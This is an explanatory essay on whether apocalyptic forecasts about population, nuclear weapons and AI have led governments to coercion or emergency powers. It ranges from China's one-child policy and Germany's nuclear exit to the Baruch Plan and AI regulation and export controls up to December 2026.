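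*Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) argues that Song used the prestige of defense science to persuade China's leaders that one child for nearly every couple was "the only way out". Few people in China had access to powerful computers, and leaders who had just lived through the chaos of Mao's last decade wanted policy to be scientific. In September 1980, the government explained its decision in an open letter to Communist Party members, warning that the population could reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century and that China would stay poor for another generation.

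*The Limits to Growth* did not call for this. In the stable world it simulated, couples had reliable contraception and averaged two children.

### Did the leaders need persuading?

Other scholars think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. Wikipedia's *One-child policy* notes that Liang Zhongtang, a demographer who took part in the discussions and opposed the policy, rejects her account. It also quotes Wang Feng and colleagues, who say the idea came from party leaders, not scientists. Whyte and colleagues agree that the leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978. The leaders wanted income per person to grow faster, and having fewer people was one way to achieve that. On this view, Song gave them a scientific-sounding reason for a decision they were already inclined towards.

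The order of events supports the critics, but not completely. In Yi's account, Vice Premier Chen Muhua first proposed the policy in 1979, with Deng Xiaoping's support, before Song warned of 4.26 billion people. The leaders decided to carry it out the following year, after his warning. Yi also says the leaders mistakenly feared a grain shortage. If so, some alarm about the future influenced them whether or not they had seen Song's charts.

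Song's projections most likely changed how many children the government allowed and how strictly it enforced the limit, but not whether it used coercion. The difference between one child and two still mattered a great deal, because far fewer couples would have wanted to break a two-child limit, though it too would have been coercive. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that China could have come close to a stable birth rate with a two-child limit and longer gaps between births. Marketplace (2010) reports that Liang persuaded the government to try a two-child policy in Yicheng, a county in northern China.

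White writes that officials enforced the stricter limit by loading pregnant women onto trucks and taking them to have abortions, destroying the homes of families who resisted, and locking up grandparents until a woman gave in. Some parents killed newborn girls so that they could try again for a boy. In 1984 the government relaxed the rule for most rural couples whose first child was a daughter, but it tightened enforcement again after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Yi writes that between 1988 and 1998, 41 million people had sterilizations and women had 110 million abortions, many of them coerced.

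China's government later claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. The figure comes from an official study in the late 1990s, which estimated births without birth planning by extending the 1950 to 1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line. By that estimate, birth planning prevented 338 million births between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised the number and credited all of it to the years after 1980. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory program. By 1998 the average rate in those countries was about 22 births per thousand people, well below the 28 projected for China without birth planning.

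### When the policy needs the forecast

The Chinese case also shows that a policy can influence the forecasts used to defend it. The 2000 census found that Chinese women were having only 1.22 children on average, and officials revised the figure up to 1.8. Yi reports that in 2007 a spokesman for the family planning commission pointed out that a rate of 1.2 would make the commission's policies unnecessary. Around 2012, a group of 17 official demographers predicted that women would have more than 4.4 children each if the government allowed everyone to have two. The government did so in 2016, and the birth rate soon fell again.

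Yi has a personal stake in this account, because he had predicted low birth rates and the government banned his book. Some upward revision was reasonable, since parents and village officials did hide births to avoid punishment. But a forecast of 4.4 was indefensible, as it was well above the rate before the one-child policy began. By then, a large bureaucracy that depended on the danger of high birth rates was also in charge of measuring them.

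### Why most democracies did not follow

People in rich democracies heard the same warnings. Ehrlich's largest audience was American, and he appeared repeatedly on *The Tonight Show*. The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* notes that in 1968 he proposed a federal population department for the United States. Congress never created the department or made large families a crime, but in 1970 it voted to pay for voluntary family planning clinics.

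American doctors sterilized some poor, Black and Native American women without proper consent in those years. These abuses had roots in an older eugenics movement. Lawsuits and publicity led to federal rules on consent. The United States had no national sterilization drive with quotas for officials to fill.

The forecast of overpopulation has supported opposite policies from the beginning. Sen points out that Malthus took the idea from the French mathematician Condorcet, who expected people to solve the problem through reason, and especially through the education of women. Malthus thought only hardship would make poor people have fewer children, so he opposed public relief for them. The two differed in how far they trusted ordinary people to make sensible decisions.

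Authoritarian power made it much easier to act on that distrust. The passage in PJ Media also describes a system that paid health workers in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan according to how many contraceptive devices they inserted. It reports coercive sterilizations in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Most of these countries had authoritarian governments for much of the period. But Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, call it a puzzle that China was the only country with a fast-growing population to adopt anything as extreme as a one-child limit, so authoritarian rule can't be the whole explanation.

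White finds part of the answer in the reach of the Communist Party, which had members in every village and long experience running mass campaigns. It also held officials to birth targets. From the early 1990s, under what people called the "one-vote veto", an official who missed the target could lose a promotion or his job even if he had met all his economic goals. This gave officials a career incentive to force women to have abortions.

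Targets also did harm in India, under both dictatorship and democracy. Sen reported in 1994 that some public clinics in northern India still insisted on sterilizing patients before giving them ordinary medical care. But Indians could vote against the worst abuses after less than a year, while people in China had no such chance during the 35 years of the one-child policy.

Romania is a useful comparison because its government coerced women to have more children rather than fewer, without any forecast of overpopulation. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu banned most abortions to increase the population, and in the 1980s state doctors examined women at their workplaces for signs of pregnancy. A state that considers births its own business may force women to have fewer children or more, and forecasts influence which policy it chooses.

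Alarm also weakened outside criticism that might have restrained these governments. In 1983, when China carried out nearly 21 million sterilizations, the United Nations gave its first population award to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of the Chinese program.

### Germany gives up nuclear power

Fear of nuclear power led Germany to adopt an expensive policy through ordinary politics. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government immediately closed almost half of Germany's reactors. That summer, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

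The accident explains the timing. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives by about twelve years on average in the autumn of 2010, and no new argument against nuclear power had appeared by March. But the accident doesn't explain why Germany reacted so strongly while France and Britain kept their reactors. Germany had had a large anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had landed on its fields. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel was largely returning to an older plan. Two weeks after Fukushima, her party also lost power in a state it had governed for nearly sixty years, and a Green became its premier.

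Decades of campaigning therefore prepared voters for the decision, and an accident triggered it. Most campaigners feared radiation, cancer and nuclear waste, and only some spoke of the end of civilization, so the German exit is better evidence about fear of technology in general than about apocalyptic framing.

### What the exit cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how German power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a computer model on hourly records from the plants and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of this came from air pollution, which they estimated killed an extra 1,100 people a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear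 Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Even the highest estimates of what Germany saved by avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller than that cost.

In the journal version of the study, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still attributed most of it to deaths from pollution, and thought policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to believe the exit was worthwhile.

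These numbers warrant caution. Researchers infer the deaths from the amount of extra pollution and from studies of how pollution affects health, a standard but uncertain method, rather than counting them directly. The total also depends on the dollar value assigned to each life. In the 2019 version, 70 percent of $12 billion divided among 1,100 deaths comes to about $7.6 million each. A lower value would shrink the total even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

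Supporters of the exit also argue that it won public backing for wind and solar power, and that Germany would have built less of both if it had kept its reactors. If that is true, the study overstates the harm, because it compares the exit with a Germany that kept its reactors and still built as much wind and solar power. But the objection holds only to the extent that the exit caused new wind farms to be built, since any that would have been built anyway could have replaced coal plants instead of reactors. Even if the true number of deaths were half the estimate, a few years of the policy could have killed as many people as the botched operations in India.

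However, nobody in Germany had to have an operation or lose a ration card, and those the government did coerce could challenge it in court. The energy company RWE sued over the first shutdown order, and the courts ruled it unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a proper hearing. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld the nuclear exit but found that power companies deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

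## Whether warnings of extinction lead to emergency powers

Officials in India and China defended forced sterilization with forecasts of hunger and poverty in their own countries. Warnings that a technology could kill everyone describe a much larger danger, but with a few exceptions, governments have not claimed larger powers in response. They have more often taken unusual powers over technology because they feared falling behind a rival, and warnings of extinction may have added to that fear.

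### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security*. They treated the declaration of a threat as a speech act, which E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words changes the situation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the parts of the process. We can see how they fit together in the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020:

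1. A speaker with authority declares an urgent threat to survival. In 2020 the speakers were mostly heads of government and their medical advisers.
2. The speaker names what is in danger, which theorists call the referent object. In this case it was the lives of citizens.
3. An audience accepts the claim, as most legislatures and most of the public did.
4. Measures that people would normally reject become legitimate. Governments ordered healthy people to stay at home for weeks.

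If the warning doesn't persuade its audience, the process stops at the third step and remains only an attempt. The size of the danger also doesn't determine whether an extreme response seems acceptable. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay about AI and national security, gives the example of a power station whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighboring country to bomb it. But if a missile killed five people in that country, bombing the launch site would seem a real option.

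Scholars disagree about the fourth step. Buzan and colleagues counted an issue as securitised only if somebody took emergency action that broke the usual rules. Floyd discusses the many critics of that requirement in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*. Almost every famous warning about technology has led to securitisation if any new law counts, but few have if the action must break the rules.

Governments routinely restrict medicines and aircraft without declaring an emergency, so critics who say that alarm leads to coercion need a strict definition of emergency powers. The *Symposium introduction* to a debate on the ethics of securitisation suggests asking whether most reasonable people would find the measure unacceptable in normal times, largely because of the harm or violence involved. Procedure matters too. A published law that a legislature can repeal and a company can challenge in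 court is ordinary regulation, even if it is strict and expensive, but detention without trial or a secret rule is not. Germany's nuclear exit was mostly ordinary regulation.

### Nathan Sears's ten cases

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action when someone warns them of a threat to all humanity. He looked at ten such warnings. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists them and names four as at least partly successful:

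| At least partly successful | Failed |
|---|---|
| Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| The ozone hole | Global warming |
| Nuclear winter | The "climate emergency" |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

In his dissertation, Sears closely studied three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty against biological weapons, and AI since 2014. He counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue called it a threat to humanity's existence and proposed extraordinary action, but states did too little to reduce the danger. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes the dissertation's abstract, which concludes that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed. When their leaders feared each other more than the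 common danger, each government protected its own country instead. He thought three things affected this: how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what the leaders believed about the threat.

Sears's coding is open to argument. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) asks whether the biological weapons treaty should count as a success when the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find that none of the many attempts to present nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has succeeded, whereas Sears counted two nuclear cases as partial successes.

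A bigger problem here is that Sears did not count coercion. His definition depends on whether states did enough to reduce a danger, so a government that censored newspapers and locked up protesters would still have failed if the danger remained. His list also leaves out overpopulation, the warning that preceded the worst coercion. His six failures in ten therefore don't show that six of the ten warnings did no harm to anyone's freedom.

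Some of his cases, though, led to ordinary laws and treaties rather than emergency powers. In May 2019 the British House of Commons declared a climate emergency. No emergency powers followed, and the next month Parliament approved a stricter emissions target in the usual way. The treaties on biological weapons and ozone limited what states and companies could make. The main exception is nuclear proliferation. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly to remove nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist, and well over 100,000 civilians died in the war and its aftermath. American leaders had warned of a mushroom cloud over an American city rather than the end of humanity, but their forecast of catastrophe helped to start the war.

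Sears wanted more securitisation of this global kind, provided that it aimed to protect humanity and not one nation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that he presented security as a largely positive way of thinking about these dangers. Belfield, who admired his work, also warned that such securitisation can justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to both sides.

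### The scientists who tried to frighten people

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb decided to scare the public into supporting international control. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, published a magazine article, "I'm a Frightened Man", which said outright that he was writing to frighten his readers. That spring a group of scientists published *One World or None*, a bestselling booklet whose title stated their remedy. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison described what an atomic bomb would do to Manhattan. Ord (2022) covers these efforts in a history of how scientists tried to control the weapon they had made.

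The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the campaign backfired. In his view, the scientists were much better at spreading fear than at persuading people to accept the remedy. When international control failed, the fear of atomic attack remained and made Americans readier to support nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. Some of the scientists had already come to a similar view. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote a few years after the campaign that in trying to frighten people into being rational, scientists had frightened many of them into hatred.

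This is probably the best historical argument that apocalyptic framing can make policy more dangerous, but Boyer's evidence is about American culture and cannot explain the whole arms race. Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, before the scientists' campaign had begun. Most Americans already wanted to keep the bomb to themselves that autumn, and the Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies would have alarmed them anyway. Kimball (2023), in *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now*, blames the arms race on mistakes in American policy after the war. The campaign most likely strengthened an existing fear, but we cannot measure by how much.

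The scientists also helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic research, a success that Boyer's critics could cite. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge instead, but it was still an extraordinary law. It gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs, made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to harm the United States. Congress was mainly worried about other countries getting the bomb.

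In at least one case, a court cited fear for everyone's survival to justify suspending a basic right. In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, which American courts almost never do. He reasoned that a wrong decision against the government might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would make press freedom meaningless. Critics worry about this argument. The ban lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, and the article appeared that November.

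### The Baruch Plan

The scientists' proposal reached the United Nations. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, told delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

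The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first. Each side wanted the other to trust it at the most dangerous moment. Two and a half weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of December, ten countries supported the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union.

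Accounts differ on how seriously anyone took the plan. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research that builds on Sears, says President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical plans like this one can win broad support, though some of that support may be shallow or cynical.

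The Baruch Plan was the closest governments have come to creating the world authority that critics of apocalyptic warnings fear. At the time, only one country had the atomic bomb, the bomb had destroyed two cities, and famous scientists were predicting the end of civilization. The plan still failed, which suggests that warnings do not readily lead to world government.

### Calls for preventive war

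Others, who believed a nuclear war was otherwise inevitable, saw a chance for the United States to win one with few losses before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts after Hiroshima thought the Soviets would need four or five years to build one.

Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to join an international system for controlling atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give in. In a speech at a London school in November 1948, Russell said he saw three choices: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he was calling for an attack. His defenders say he only supported a conditional threat. Russell denied for years that he had favored preventive war, but in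 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had favored threatening it, and that you can't make such a threat unless you are prepared to carry it out.

Russell's reasoning has the same structure as Olle Häggström's example of the doomsday weapon in Germany. He accepted a high risk of killing millions of people to prevent a larger disaster that he thought nearly certain. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war has followed. This doesn't prove the danger was imaginary, because luck may have played a large part. But a war in 1948 would certainly have killed people to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened.

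Some American officials also argued for preventive war. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman's advisers had considered and rejected preventive war that spring, and Truman never ordered one.

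So an apocalyptic forecast led intelligent and humane people to recommend an atrocity, and the institutions that would have had to carry it out refused. Russell later became the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. He was as afraid of nuclear war as ever, but by then both sides had the bomb, and his fear led him to support nearly the opposite policy.

### A pause in genetics and a treaty on ozone

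In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumors into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of work until they understood the risks.

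Nobody had the power to enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the scientists it funded. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard for several months while a panel of residents studied it, then let it go ahead. Congress considered national laws but passed none. The NIH relaxed its rules as scientists gained experience and nothing terrible happened.

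The warnings here were serious but modest. Berg's letter warned of hazards that might prove real, and few people mentioned the end of humanity. It also helped the pause that only a few dozen laboratories had to be persuaded, most of them depended on public money, and little profit was at stake yet. Even so, the pause held only where scientists worked in the open. At about the same time, the Soviet government was setting up a secret organization called Biopreparat to use the new biology for weapons.

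Governments did use compulsion to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main gases. Later amendments ended nearly all production, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

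The protocol relies partly on threats, since it restricts trade with countries that don't join. Companies that break the national laws implementing it can be fined, and smugglers have gone to prison. But legislatures passed those laws, and the burden on ordinary people was having to use a different kind of refrigerator. A few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes, and no military need depended on damaging the ozone layer. Sears's theory fits this case well, because the great powers could agree on a danger that gave none of them an advantage over another.

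### From extinction to enforcement

AI resembles the atomic bomb more than the ozone hole in this respect, because governments hope to gain power from it. The case for coercion over AI goes well beyond the claim that it might kill everyone. It needs roughly these steps:

1. Somebody may soon build AI that could kill everyone.
2. Nobody will learn how to make it safe in time.
3. One reckless developer is enough, so stopping most of them will not do.
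4. Voluntary pauses and ordinary national laws won't stop them all.
5. Governments must therefore watch for violators and use force against them if necessary.
6. Doing so would cause less harm than the disaster it prevents.

A warning of extinction is only the first of the six steps. Many people who accept it reject one of the others, and those who accept all six still disagree about what should be watched and who should use force.

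The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nearly all have been beneficial or had mixed effects, but we may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, the world would have about 8,000 attackers, and the police would have to stop virtually all of them. Bostrom therefore considers constant surveillance of everyone, including a wearable device with cameras and microphones, and some form of effective global government.

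Bostrom did not claim that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he acknowledged that a surveillance state could become a tyranny. His critics think he gives that danger too little weight. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued in 2008 that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because past dictatorships faced richer and freer rivals abroad and a world government would face none. Bostrom would answer that this is a reason to compare the two risks, and that in some imaginable cases the black ball is worse. That seems right, but nobody can reliably estimate either risk.

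His example also fits AI poorly at present. Training the most capable systems takes enormous data centers, so a government that wanted to control them would need to inspect some companies and chip factories, not private homes. If better methods let people train such systems on a few ordinary machines, the case for watching individuals would apply again.

In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a treaty, backed by the threat of airstrikes, that would ban large AI training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. Governments would track every advanced chip and lower the legal limit on the size of training runs as methods improved. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares suggested requiring international monitoring of any group of more than eight of the best chips of 2024.

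Most of this would be ordinary law in a country whose legislature ratified the treaty. A company that wanted to train a large model would be in the same position as one that wanted to enrich uranium. The airstrikes are different because international law allows force only in self-defense or with the approval of the UN Security Council, and a country that never signed the treaty would not have consented to its terms. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that the threat is meant to make airstrikes unnecessary, and Russell expected his own threat to work the same way. But in both cases the country most worth threatening may not back down, and in Yudkowsky's case it may already have nuclear weapons.

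Peter Thiel accepts that people will make this argument and fears that they will win it. In lectures and interviews in 2025, he said that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. In his account, frightened people would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament, and that government would stop science and leave people nowhere to escape to. He can cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky as serious people who propose global enforcement.

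Thiel has no example of the later steps. The Baruch Plan failed when fear was at its height, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded without creating a world state. He also makes an apocalyptic forecast of his own, in which the danger is a tyranny rather than a machine, and uses it to argue against measures that could otherwise seem reasonable. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist might welcome the tools of Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, which sells to armies and police forces. Governments bought those tools to fight terrorists and foreign enemies, not because they feared AI.

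### What governments had done by December 2026

Members of the US Congress have responded to warnings about AI mainly by writing bills. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy wanted a "kill switch", but senators said that nothing was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

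By early December there were three stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a license before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. It would also allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Those orders are the closest the bills come to an emergency power, but Congress would grant that power openly and in advance, and none of the three bills is law.

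The sponsors also give reasons other than preventing catastrophe. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The European Union has gone further through ordinary legislation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The law mentions loss of control over AI among many other risks. An elected parliament and the member governments approved it after three years of public argument, and companies can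 challenge the Commission in court.

The White House has acted with less legal authority. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block anything (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the latest models, but a White House official denied that it gave approvals (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

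Officials finished a framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says outsiders don't know which models it covers. In late September the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the force had given the leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

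A company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse a voluntary request, and it is hard to appeal against a rule nobody has published. This is therefore the best current example of control over AI outside normal law. It is still far from martial law, since it affects only a few very large companies and their customers. The June order's stated concern was models that are good at hacking, and it gave national security agencies early access. Extinction warnings may have made officials more attentive, but any intelligence service would worry about programs that can break into computers even without them.

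Export controls have the clearest connection with rivalry. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly on the grounds that they would help the Chinese military. In November 2026 it extended the licensing rules to data centers elsewhere that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A 2018 act of Congress gives officials unusual freedom to issue such rules without first asking for public comment, and leaves companies little chance of overturning them in court.

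| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Basis | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force | Published law, open to appeal | Safety and rights |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Not law | Would be published law | Dangerous models |
| White House review of new models | Operating | Executive order and unpublished framework | Hacking and national security |
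| Controls on AI chips | In force and expanding | Published rules, with little court review | Rivalry with China |

### Fear of extinction and fear of losing

With both nuclear weapons and AI, governments have taken more unusual measures out of fear of a rival than out of fear of extinction. After the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, for example, a committee of scientists advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and some of its members warned that the weapon would endanger humanity. Truman went ahead in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build one first. By the mid-1980s the two countries had built most of the world's roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads.

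The comparison is not entirely fair, because a government that fears losing can respond by doing things it already likes doing, such as building weapons and keeping secrets, while one that fears extinction usually has to give something up. Extinction warnings might therefore have led to less coercion because governments ignored them, and a government that believed one could behave quite differently. India and China show how far a state may go when it accepts a forecast and has citizens it can easily force to comply.

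The two fears are also hard to separate. A warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that AI would be extremely powerful, and an official may take that mainly as a reason to get it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must win the race to superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner* counted 31 uses of "national security" in his text and six of "humanity", and recommends describing AI itself, rather than China, as the threat. That would probably help, since a common enemy gives rivals a reason to cooperate. But the atomic scientists described the bomb itself as the threat, and their government was still building a much more powerful one within five years.
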